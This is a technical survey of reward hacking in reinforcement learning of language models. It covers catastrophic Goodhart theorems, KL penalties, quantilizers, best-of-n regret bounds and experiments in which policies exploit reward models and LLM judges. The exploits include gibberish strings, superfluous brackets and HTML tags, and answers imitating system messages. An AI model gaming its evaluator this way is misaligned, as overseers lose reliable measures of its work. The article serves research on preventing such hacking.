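A normal distribution is light-tailed. Power laws, in which P(r > t) falls like 1/t³ for example, are heavy-tailed.

Their main theorem says that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target M, however high, and any allowance ε > 0, however small, there is a policy π with

E_π[r] > M and KL(π‖π0) < ε.

The proof is an application of the cost formula. Shift the rewards so that the base policy's average is zero, and choose a gain c and a threshold t much larger than c. The new policy raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, multiplying the probabilities of all such responses by the same factor, and shrinks the rest to compensate. Since a fraction c/t of its responses now score more than t, its average reward is at least about c. Its divergence is at most about

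(c/t)·log(1/P(r > t)),

which is α·log(α/q) with α = c/t and q = P(r > t), after dropping a term that only lowers it. Because the tail is heavy, for any a > 0 the probability P(r > t) exceeds exp(−a·t) once t is large enough. The logarithm is then less than a·t and the whole cost less than a·c. As a can be as small as one likes, the cost goes to zero while the gain stays at c.

Suppose the rewards follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution that Kwa and colleagues use as an illustration, and let c be 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy has to exceed the threshold once in 100 responses. The base policy does so about once in 900 million responses, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, the policy has to exceed it only once in 10,000 responses, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0024 nats for at least the same gain.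 If the tail were exponential, with P(r > t) = exp(−t), the KL divergence would be nearly 10 nats at both thresholds.

A companion theorem limits how much the average of a light-tailed quantity can change when the KL divergence is small. So if true reward u is light-tailed and the evaluator's error is heavy-tailed, E_π[r] can grow without limit as the divergence goes to zero, while E_π[u] approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They proved a similar result for selection that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold, so the KL divergence is not the only cause. If the errors are independent and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true reward, raising the threshold eventually brings average true reward back to where it started.

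These theorems prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds one. For a heavy-tailed reward, the sum Z in the formula for π* is infinite at every β, so the penalized objective has no optimum, and many different sequences of policies increase it without limit. Kwa and colleagues write that the outcome then depends on the training dynamics, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow than that divergence shrinks to zero. The construction also raises the probability of responses that training would first have to find. The policies with the lowest divergence rely on the rarest responses, which a training run is least likely to sample.

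The theorem is also limited because a language model with a finite context can write only finitely many strings, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. It still matters in practice if the rewards look heavy-tailed up to very large values. A reward model with an unrestricted numerical output could produce such rewards, but a judge that answers YES or NO can't. For scores between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in average score to √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a rise of at most 0.1.

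Developers could also force a reward into a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues warn that this distorts the goal when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent would learn to ignore very large gains and losses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence in the penalty with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that can penalize large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. A fixed limit on this divergence also limits the average reward, even for a class of heavy tails that fall more slowly than an exponential but faster than a power law.

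*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, however little information a proxy can carry about the true reward, some proxy exists for which optimization with a strong enough KL penalty for leaving the starting policy improves on current performance. Developers would still have to find that proxy and the right penalty strength.

### Light-tailed errors

The opposite case looks much better. Kwa and colleagues' theorem for it assumes that true reward and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other under the base policy, and that true reward has no upper limit. (The condition of independence is missing from the printed theorem but appears in the paper's discussion.) If π*_β is the optimal policy for penalty weight β, then

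E[u] under π*_β → ∞ as β → 0.

Weakening the penalty therefore raises true reward without bound, although the evaluator still makes mistakes and the policy still exploits them.

At least for tails that fall faster than every exponential, this follows from the form of the tilt. Since r = u + e, the tilt exp(r/β) is the product of exp(u/β) and exp(e/β). When u and e are independent, the second factor changes only the distribution of the error, so true reward has the same distribution as if the policy had trained on u itself. Cov(u, e) stays at zero throughout, and E[u] rises at a rate of Var(u).

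But the condition of independence is demanding. A reward model's errors tend to depend on features such as length or confident tone, which also affect quality. Replacing independence with the milder requirement that errors average zero at every level of quality is not enough, as an example in the paper shows. True reward follows a standard normal distribution. For responses with true reward between −1 and 1, the error is normal with variance 4, and for all others it is zero. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so selecting ever more strictly for score can never raise average true reward above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because the best responses in the middle group need the least luck to score highly.)

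Kwa and colleagues also use this kind of dependence to reconcile their theorem with the experiments of Gao and colleagues, in which true reward fell under strong optimization. If the errors there were light-tailed, as they appear to be in open reward models, they cannot have been independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues leave open the alternative that the OpenAI reward models in those experiments had heavy-tailed errors.

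### Tests of two reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. On the random tokens, the smaller model's rewards looked approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Starling's rewards on the Llama texts looked approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant sample, because a real base policy writes text of that kind.

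A sample of 16,000 responses provides little evidence about responses much rarer than 1 in 16,000, while the theorem is about the far end of the tail. The gradient-guided search was meant to reach further into the tail, and its best string scored only about 2.6 points above the base policy's average. This is evidence against extreme rewards, but the search ran for only 1,000 iterations in a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences, and Kwa and colleagues say a stronger method might find extreme rewards that theirs missed.

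The tests also measured the proxy reward, which is the sum of the true reward and the error, because nobody could observe the error itself. A light-tailed sum usually has light-tailed parts, though exceptions are possible. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and the result may not carry over to other evaluators. The gibberish attack described earlier made another reward model overrate strange inputs by far more than Starling did in this search. But the attack does not show whether the tail is heavy, because that depends on how often a base policy would produce such inputs.

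Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has. Many developers now train without a KL penalty, which supports this conclusion.

### The penalty in current training

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops the explicit KL term (*Sparse but Critical*, 2026). *MiMo* (2025), a report on a reasoning model of that name, says that removing the term let the policy improve further without making training unstable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) lists the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among those that have dropped the penalty when training on rewards based on fixed rules, and the Kimi team among those that have kept it for stability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left the penalty out because the two GPUs used for training could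 not hold the policy and a copy of the base policy at once.

Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point over a whole run, and runs are getting longer. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports extending the training of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300, with performance still improving when training stopped.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL penalty in its objective but varies the strength by subject, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics, where this can give better results. That choice fits the optimal-policy formula. When the evaluator checks a final answer by a fixed rule, there are fewer errors to exploit, and the penalty mainly discourages solutions that the base policy rarely finds.

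Even where training keeps a KL penalty, the penalty may be too weak to exclude much. *Euston* (2026) used β = 0.001 with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. At that weight, one point of reward offsets 1,000 nats of divergence (see the table above). GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides by the standard deviation s. A weight of β then acts like β·s on the original scale, and s is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1. This β is also below 0.0019, the weight under which the attack string from Kwa and colleagues' search would gain more reward than it loses to the penalty, although the two reward scales are not comparable. *Euston* relied on the reward instead, and avoided calling any model during training so that the policy would have no model judge to exploit.

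Some KL penalties measure distance from a recent version of the policy instead of the base policy. They limit how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move from the base policy, because the reference point moves with the policy. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) has such a penalty, with β = 0.04, measured from the version of the policy that generated the current samples. Without the penalty, training collapsed when rewards were sparse.

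The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. Training programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that one way of putting the estimate into the objective gives a biased gradient. Training with a biased gradient may not move the policy toward π*. In the paper's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, versions with unbiased gradients always did better. DeepSeek's developers corrected their own estimator for a similar reason. The old version gave huge weights to tokens that were much less likely under the current policy than under the base policy, which made the updates noisy.

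### Whether the penalty delays hacking or prevents it

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with and without a KL penalty on several kinds of evaluator, and tuned the strength of the penalty for their reward-model experiments. They also tested their own alternative, gradient regularization, which discourages the policy from settling where small changes in its parameters would change the reward sharply. The mathematics rows show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and the last two rows show how often a model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers.

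| Evaluator and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| LLM judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| LLM judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

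With fixed rules as the reward, the KL penalty made no difference or did harm. With an LLM judge, it kept the larger policy useful, whereas training without regularization ruined the model by filling its answers with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. The smaller policy gained much less from the penalty, so the penalty won't always help as much as it did with the larger one.

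*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also found that the effect of a KL penalty depends on the evaluator. The penalty made the policy much better when the reward model was an ordinary one, but worse when it was a pessimistic one, trained not to overrate unfamiliar responses. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, policies trained against an LLM judge hacked it at every penalty weight tested, from 0.001 to 0.1.

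According to the optimal-policy formula, a KL penalty can either prevent hacking or only delay it. If an exploit's extra reward is less than β times its improbability under the base policy, measured in nats, the optimal policy hardly uses it, and the penalty can prevent the hacking as long as training heads toward that optimum. If the extra reward is greater, the optimal policy hacks, and the penalty can only delay this. On Liu and colleagues' scale of 0 to 9, a gain of 5 points at β = 0.1 outweighs 50 nats, leaving aside GRPO's rescaling, so even the strongest penalty they tried might have allowed fairly improbable exploits. Ackermann and colleagues' accuracies do not show whether their penalty prevented hacking or postponed it past the end of the run. One could find out by measuring the exploit's probability under the base policy or by training for much longer.

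Another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues suggests that distance from the base policy is not the only factor in which errors a policy uses. They kept the KL penalty but periodically replaced its reference with the current policy. In theory, the optimum after i rounds with penalty weight β is the same as for a single penalty of weight β/i, so the resets should only let the policy move further from the base policy. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a stronger reward model to measure true reward. A policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference, and no fixed penalty weight matched the resets. Late in each round, after the reward had levelled off and the gradients had shrunk, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. Ackermann and colleagues take this as evidence that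 the path a policy takes through training affects which of the reward model's errors it ends up using.

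## Guarantees between the average case and the worst case

A KL penalty limits the average of log(π/π0), where π/π0 is how many times more often the trained policy gives a response than the base policy. The average can stay small while a few rare responses become hundreds of thousands of times more likely, which is how the gibberish string reached 43% in the four-response example. Limiting the ratio itself gives a much stronger guarantee that holds no matter how wrong the evaluator is.

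### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a limit in 2015. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person would be to take them. For a language model the actions are responses, the proxy reward ranks them, and the trusted distribution can be the base policy. (From here on, q is a fraction that the designers choose, not the probability of a string.)

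Take the highest-scoring responses that together have probability q under the base policy. The quantilizer gives each of them with probability π0(y)/q and never gives any other response. If one response straddles the boundary, only part of its probability counts. So for every response,

π_q(y) ≤ π0(y)/q.

Now let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and summing over responses gives

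E[c] under π_q ≤ (1/q) · E[c] under π0.

The proof works for any ranking, and the designers don't need to know the cost function. Suppose one in a million of the base policy's responses would cause a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes it at most once in ten thousand responses. A policy that maximized the score might cause it every time.

A weaker limit on π/π0 would give less protection. If a policy gives some response M times as often as the base policy does, and only that response causes harm, then the expected harm is M times as large. The largest value of π/π0 is therefore the largest factor by which expected harm can grow, provided harm is never negative. The blog post *When to use quantilization* explains that, among all policies that keep this ratio at or below 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward because it gives the top-scoring responses as much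 probability as the limit allows.

The bound also gives a floor under true reward. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides performance into a stated reward and an unstated remainder. With u = r − e as before, the remainder is −e. If the evaluator never underrates a response, e is a non-negative cost, and

E[u] ≥ E[r] − (1/q) · (average error of the base policy),

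where E[u] and E[r] are the quantilizer's averages. In the four-response example the base policy's average error is 0.40. At q = 0.2 the quantilizer's proxy reward is 8.0, so its true reward is at least 6.0, compared with 3.2 for the base policy. At q = 0.01 the floor falls to −32, although the actual true reward would be almost 8. The floor is so low because it allows for the possibility that all the error lies in the top 1% of responses.

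The assumption that errors go only one way is important. If the evaluator can also underrate responses without limit, the base policy might have large hidden losses offset by large hidden benefits. Selecting by score could then keep the losses and discard the benefits. Carey proved that in this case only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. In one task, the true goal was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, and the proxy reward was how far it leaned forward. Policies trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers earned more true reward each time. Compared with plain imitation of the recordings, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat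 worse on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand recordings, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

### Best-of-n and the weakness of a KL bound

Best-of-n sampling obeys the same kind of bound with n in place of 1/q. The cost of the response it returns can't exceed the total cost of all n draws, and each draw has the base policy's average cost. Therefore

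E[c] under best-of-n ≤ n · E[c] under π0.

This would hold even if a malicious judge always picked the worst of the n responses. Commenters on the blog post *Explained simply: quantilizers* recommend best-of-n as simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100 that is 3.62 nats. Mroueh also bounded the Rényi divergences, which weight large probability ratios more heavily as their order α rises. As α goes to infinity, the bound approaches log n, which corresponds to a largest ratio of n.

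The KL divergence alone gives a much weaker guarantee. A policy with a divergence of 3.62 nats could produce the one-in-a-million disaster 31% of the time, while best-of-100 produces it at most 0.01% of the time. This is possible because the disaster's improbability affects the divergence only through its logarithm. For heavy-tailed losses, a KL bound doesn't limit the average, whereas a bound on the probability ratio still limits it to a known multiple of the base policy's average.

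The four-response example shows the difference clearly.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Largest π/π0 | Share of gibberish | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100, or quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1.6 | 100 | 0.01% | 8.0 |
| KL optimum, β = 2 | 0.8 | 1,480 | 0.15% | 6.4 |
| KL optimum, β = 1.285 | 1.6 | 47,600 | 4.8% | 6.9 |
| KL optimum, β = 1 | 6.0 | 430,000 | 43% | 4.3 |

The policy with β = 1.285 has the same divergence as best-of-100 but outputs the gibberish string almost 500 times as often. Its proxy reward is higher, 8.2 against 8.0, because the evaluator overrates that string.

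When a judge can only accept or reject, the optimal policy with a KL penalty also has a limit on how much more likely it makes any response than the base policy does. It multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, which is below 1/a, where a is the share of the base policy's responses that the judge accepts. As the penalty weakens, the policy approaches a quantilizer with q = a. This limit is reassuring on easy problems, but on a problem where the judge accepts only one response in ten thousand, expected harm may rise by a factor of up to 10,000.

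Repeated selection weakens the guarantee. Suppose each round draws eight responses, keeps the best and makes the resulting distribution the new base policy. Seven rounds are then equivalent to best-of-2,097,152, which returns the gibberish 88% of the time. GRPO changes the policy more gradually, but limiting the ratio between successive policies would still put almost no limit on the change over the whole run. A KL penalty has the same problem if its reference policy moves. The guarantee also weakens over long tasks. An agent that quantilizes each of 20 successive actions with q = 0.5 can raise the probability of a particular sequence by a factor of about a million. MIRI noted in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

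The bound is also only as good as the trusted distribution. Demski and Garrabrant asked where such distributions come from, and how designers would estimate the expected error and choose an acceptable risk. They worried that adjusting q would seem to improve performance until the system failed, possibly without warning. Like a KL penalty, the bound does little against exploits that the base policy already uses often. For the confident wrong solution in the example, multiplying 10% by 100 gives a bound above 100%, which sets no limit.

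### The cost in performance

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers quantilizers among several ways to limit how strongly a system optimizes when it acts. The intuition is that a system needs more optimization pressure to discover reward hacking than to discover the desired behaviour. But DeepMind's researchers expect the limit to reduce performance significantly, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and they do not think the method will be worth that loss.

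This objection is serious because the limit on π/π0 used in the proof of the bound applies to good responses as much as to bad ones. If the base policy solves a problem once in ten million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 100,000. Some useful training would fit within a moderate limit. In Ackermann and colleagues' fixed-rule experiments, the smaller policy improved from 3.0% to 52.1%, which required correct answers to become at least 17 times more likely on some problems, so q could be no higher than about 0.06. But developers also use reinforcement learning to obtain abilities that the base policy barely has, and a limit tight enough to exclude rare exploits would exclude those abilities too.

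### An adversary that changes the reward

A KL penalty has a worst-case guarantee of its own, against an adversary who changes the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, imagine a game in which the agent chooses a policy and the adversary then subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response. The adversary has a budget. For a single prompt, and with β as the penalty weight (the paper uses β for its inverse), the budget is

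Σ π0(y)·exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

Maximizing reward with a KL penalty is then the same problem as maximizing reward against this adversary:

max over π of {E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0)} = max over π of min over Δ of E[r − Δ].

To see why, fix a policy and let the adversary choose

Δ(y) = β·log(π(y)/π0(y)).

The sum in the budget becomes Σ π(y), which is exactly 1, and the average reduction is β·KL(π‖π0), the same as the penalty. No other choice within the budget can take away more. For any Δ,

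E[Δ] − β·KL(π‖π0) = β·Σ π(y)·log(π0(y)·exp(Δ(y)/β)/π(y)),

and because the logarithm is concave, the right-hand side is at most β times the logarithm of the budget sum. That logarithm is zero or less whenever the adversary stays within the budget.

In this game the policy is the defender. The adversary, which alters the reward, is a mathematical device with no counterpart in a real training run. In the claim that an optimizer is an adversary, the roles are reversed, and the policy attacks a fixed evaluator. Despite the paper's title, the theorem therefore doesn't support the view that a policy trained with a KL penalty attacks its reward model.

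At β = 2 in the four-response example, the adversary subtracts 14.6 points from the reward for the gibberish, 2.6 from the correct solution and 0.6 from the confident wrong solution, and adds 3.4 to the plain wrong one. All four responses then have a reward of 5.4, so the policy can't do better by shifting its probabilities, as is usual at equilibrium in a game. The penalized objective also equals 5.4, and Brekelmans and colleagues' guarantee is that the policy's average reward will be at least this high for any change to the rewards within the adversary's budget.

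The guarantee covers only errors within the budget, and a real evaluator's errors may exceed it. The sum is already at its limit of 1 when Δ is zero everywhere, so the adversary can lower some rewards only by raising others. An evaluator that only overrates responses always exceeds the budget. Subtracting β·log S from the guaranteed reward restores the guarantee, where S = Σ π0(y)·exp(e(y)/β) and e(y) is the evaluator's actual error on response y. In the example, S is 1.66 at β = 2, so the guaranteed true reward is 4.4 and the actual true reward is 6.4. At β = 1, the gibberish alone raises S to about 492, so the guaranteed true reward falls to 0.8, while the actual true reward is 4.3.

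A stronger penalty protects against larger errors, but it also makes the policy give up reward that the evaluator measured correctly. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrated this trade-off in a small grid world, where an agent earned 5 points for collecting a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. A strong penalty let the policy withstand large reductions in reward but lowered the value of its penalized objective, while a weak penalty left the policy almost deterministic and able to withstand only small reductions.

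### Training against the worst correlated reward

The adversary's budget in that theorem comes from the form of the penalty, and designers may have no reason to believe that the true reward lies within it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which designers can at least estimate. They then train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has this correlation.

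Suppose both rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Any candidate for the true reward then has the form

u = ρ·r + √(1 − ρ²)·w,

where w also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with r. The designers know nothing else about w, so the adversary makes it as low as possible wherever the policy has moved away from the base policy. The worst average true reward for a given policy is

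ρ·E[r] − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − E[r]²),

in which χ² = Σ (π(y) − π0(y))²/π0(y) is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. For agents that act over many steps, Liu, Sun and Zheng use the same formula with the frequencies of states and actions in place of the probabilities of responses. They prove that this worst-case value is a lower bound on the policy's improvement in true reward, as long as the true reward has the assumed correlation and the policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

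The chi-squared divergence is the average of π/π0 under the policy, minus 1, so it is far more sensitive to rare strings than the KL divergence is. In the four-response example, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.88. The optimal policy for β = 1 has a KL divergence of 6.0 but a chi-squared divergence of about 185,000. Under the worst possible true reward with a 0.88 correlation to the proxy, that policy would score about 480 points below the base policy. By the same calculation, the best-of-100 policy is guaranteed to score at least 2.6 points above the base policy.

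The formula allows a loss of 480 points, which is absurd in a task where true reward runs from 0 to 8, because a reward can be extremely low on a one-in-a-million string without much effect on its variance. Liu, Sun and Zheng recognize the danger of excessive caution and offer a second version, in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. In a traffic simulation, for example, the features might be commuting time, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. Designers can then see which weights would hurt the policy most.

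They tested the first version in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and tomato watering, and on a language-model task. They left the second version out of the glucose and language-model tests, where the proxy and the true reward each depend on a single feature. Every policy trained only on the proxy. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions, which carried a large weight in the true reward. In the language-model task, a model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward and one with 8 billion supplied the true reward. They mainly compared their method with ORPO, an earlier method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward.

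The new methods had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the new methods maximize that return and were evaluated at the same correlation used in training. Liu, Sun and Zheng also chose that correlation, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across the tasks, by searching for the value with the best worst-case return. A more independent test drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic tasks. The unrestricted version had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The version with known features did best at some correlations, but its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

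Part of ORPO's weakness came from its implementation. The method estimates the ratio π/π0 with a separate network, which the original version trained too little. As a result, policies still visited states that the base policy had rarely or never reached. Training the network more thoroughly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case return without changing the objective. This problem is smaller for a single response from a language model, because the response's probability under each policy can be computed directly.

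### Low training error and high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on a dataset. For a trained policy, regret is more relevant. Regret is the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the trained one. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) proves that low error on the data does not guarantee low regret after optimization.

For a fixed data distribution that gives every response some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. If the least likely response has probability p and the average absolute error is ε, then no single error can exceed ε/p, and a policy that maximizes the score has a regret of at most 2ε/p. But for any fixed ε, however small, some data distributions make a badly overrated response so rare that it hardly affects the average. The attack string that Kwa and colleagues found had a probability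 of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under a chat model. With p that small, no dataset could confirm the accuracy that the guarantee would require.

A slight change to the four-response example produces this mismatch. If the evaluator scores the confident wrong solution correctly, the gibberish response is its only error. Its average error under the base policy is then 0.00002, so it would look nearly perfect on any test set of ordinary size. But a policy that maximizes the score always outputs the gibberish and gets a true reward of 0, when 8 is possible.

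Regularization reduces the damage, but *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that similar failures persist with the kinds of penalty developers commonly use. In the modified example, the optimal policy with a KL penalty has a true reward of 7.0 at β = 2 and 4.4 at β = 1. A limit on π/π0 connects error and regret more directly. If no response becomes more than M times as likely as under π0, the average error grows by at most a factor of M, so with M = 100 it stays below 0.002.

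For best-of-n, this trade-off determines how much sampling is worthwhile. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) bounds regret in terms of n, the reward model's error and the base policy's coverage of the responses a good policy would give. Let ε now be the root-mean-square error under the base policy. The average error of the selected responses is at most √n·ε, while the loss from failing to draw a good response shrinks roughly like 1/n. The two balance when n is proportional to ε^(−2/3), giving regret proportional to ε^(2/3). The paper shows that best-of-n cannot improve on this rate. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 10 therefore reduces regret only by a factor of about 4.6, and drawing more than the optimal number of samples may increase regret.

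*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues against using squared error as the measure, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n returns. The paper also adds a penalty to best-of-n, based on a divergence that measures how much of a policy's probability exceeds M times the base policy's. With an appropriate penalty strength, performance provably does not decay as n grows, so extra samples no longer lead to reward hacking. Developers would have to choose that strength without observing the true reward.

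## Which flaws a policy finds by sampling

A limit on KL divergence or on π/π0 covers every error an evaluator might make, including errors on responses that never come up in training. In a real run, the policy exploits only a few of those errors. The ones it exploits depend on which responses it samples, how often the evaluator accepts them, and how quickly the algorithm makes accepted responses more common.

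### How a rare rewarded response grows

The alignment research group Geodesic illustrates this growth with a toy policy that chooses among a few fixed responses. Each response i has a number θᵢ, its logit, and its probability πᵢ is proportional to exp(θᵢ). Training that follows the gradient of the average reward r̄ changes the logits at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = πᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄).

The factor rᵢ − r̄ is the advantage. The factor πᵢ appears because a reward has no effect until the policy samples the response that earns it. If two responses have the same advantage, the more common one gains more from each update.

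Suppose there are only two responses, an exploit with probability π and an ordinary answer that scores Δ less. The formula then gives

dπ/dt = 2Δ · π² · (1 − π)².

While the exploit is rare, its probability π grows at a rate proportional to π². Starting from π₀, it takes about 1/(2Δπ₀) units of training time to become common, so an exploit that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times as long. The optimal policy under a KL penalty depends on the starting probability only through its logarithm, so a string that dominates that policy may still be much too rare for a real run to find.

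Real updates use a limited number of samples, so chance also affects which response a policy settles on. Geodesic simulated many runs from the same starting policy, with two responses that earned the same high reward. The runs settled on different responses, depending on which one the policy had sampled more in the first few steps.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a run needs. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works. They chose the puzzles to control how often a model would switch tools after the key failed, then trained the models with GRPO. The reward was correct here, but GRPO would treat a wrongly rewarded action the same way.

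Before each run they calculated the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch tools and win. If an attempt at problem i does so with probability qᵢ and each group has N attempts, that number is

Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N],

with the sum running over all groups in the run. About 35 expected successes gave even odds that the policy would learn to switch, 10 gave odds of about one in ten, and 80 about nine in ten. When switching was very rare, none of 90 runs learned it, and training removed between a quarter and a half of the little probability it had, because the key kept earning rewards. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the less extreme of those levels. The policy's failure to find the action was a matter of budget.

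In most of these runs, the policy also learned to switch either for all nine test rules or for none. Of 210 runs, it learned to switch for none in 138, for all nine in 53 and for only some in 19. In one run, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one rule, yet its probability of using the tool on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A policy can therefore learn to use an exploit on prompts where it has never tried it, as long as the exploit has succeeded often enough on others.

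### Exposure

For a flaw in an evaluator, the probability of a rewarded sample is the product of two others. Propensity, p, is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and the other factor is the evaluator's false-positive rate on it, FPR. Their product is the exposure, and a training step that draws N responses yields on average

N · p · FPR

wrongly rewarded samples of that pattern. Lyu and colleagues tested whether this number, measured before training, predicts which flaw a policy exploits first.

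Lyu and colleagues used 14 patterns of empty answer, such as stray symbols, unsupported claims of correctness and text that imitates a system message. Only 19 of the 174,760 answers that the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gave to the candidate problems fit any of these patterns, so even a judge that accepted every such answer would reward fewer than 0.03 per training step. To make the patterns more common, the researchers briefly fine-tuned the policy before reinforcement learning on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them. They made three starting policies this way, rotating the percentages so that each pattern had each percentage once.

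They trained these policies against seven judges. Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four core judges on both hard and easy problems, nine used three further judges on hard problems, and three were unseeded controls. A hidden program checked the answers but gave no reward. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test outputs that showed it and got a wrong answer past the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

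In all 12 runs that ended in exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. In five of those runs, that pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

| Predictor | AUROC on the 24 core runs | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern top |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate | 0.937 | 6 of 12 |
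| Propensity | 0.847 | 2 of 12 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 | not applicable |

AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Exposure and false-positive rate have similar AUROCs, probably because most judges reject most of the patterns, and either predictor can rule those out. Predicting which of several accepted patterns a policy will exploit first is harder, and exposure did this much better than false-positive rate. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading guide to whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, the same policies exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but exploited the weaker model it was built from, with an accuracy of 0.933, in only one.

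In the main runs, no pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewarded samples per step became exploited. Of the 13 seeded runs on hard problems in which at least one pattern reached that level, 12 ended in exploitation, compared with none of the eight in which no pattern reached it. The step at which exploitation began was nearly inversely proportional to the pattern's exposure, as the toy model would suggest. The three unseeded control runs showed no exploitation, even though they used the most vulnerable of the core judges, while all three matching seeded runs did. In another unseeded run, only five of 76,800 samples showed any of the 14 patterns.

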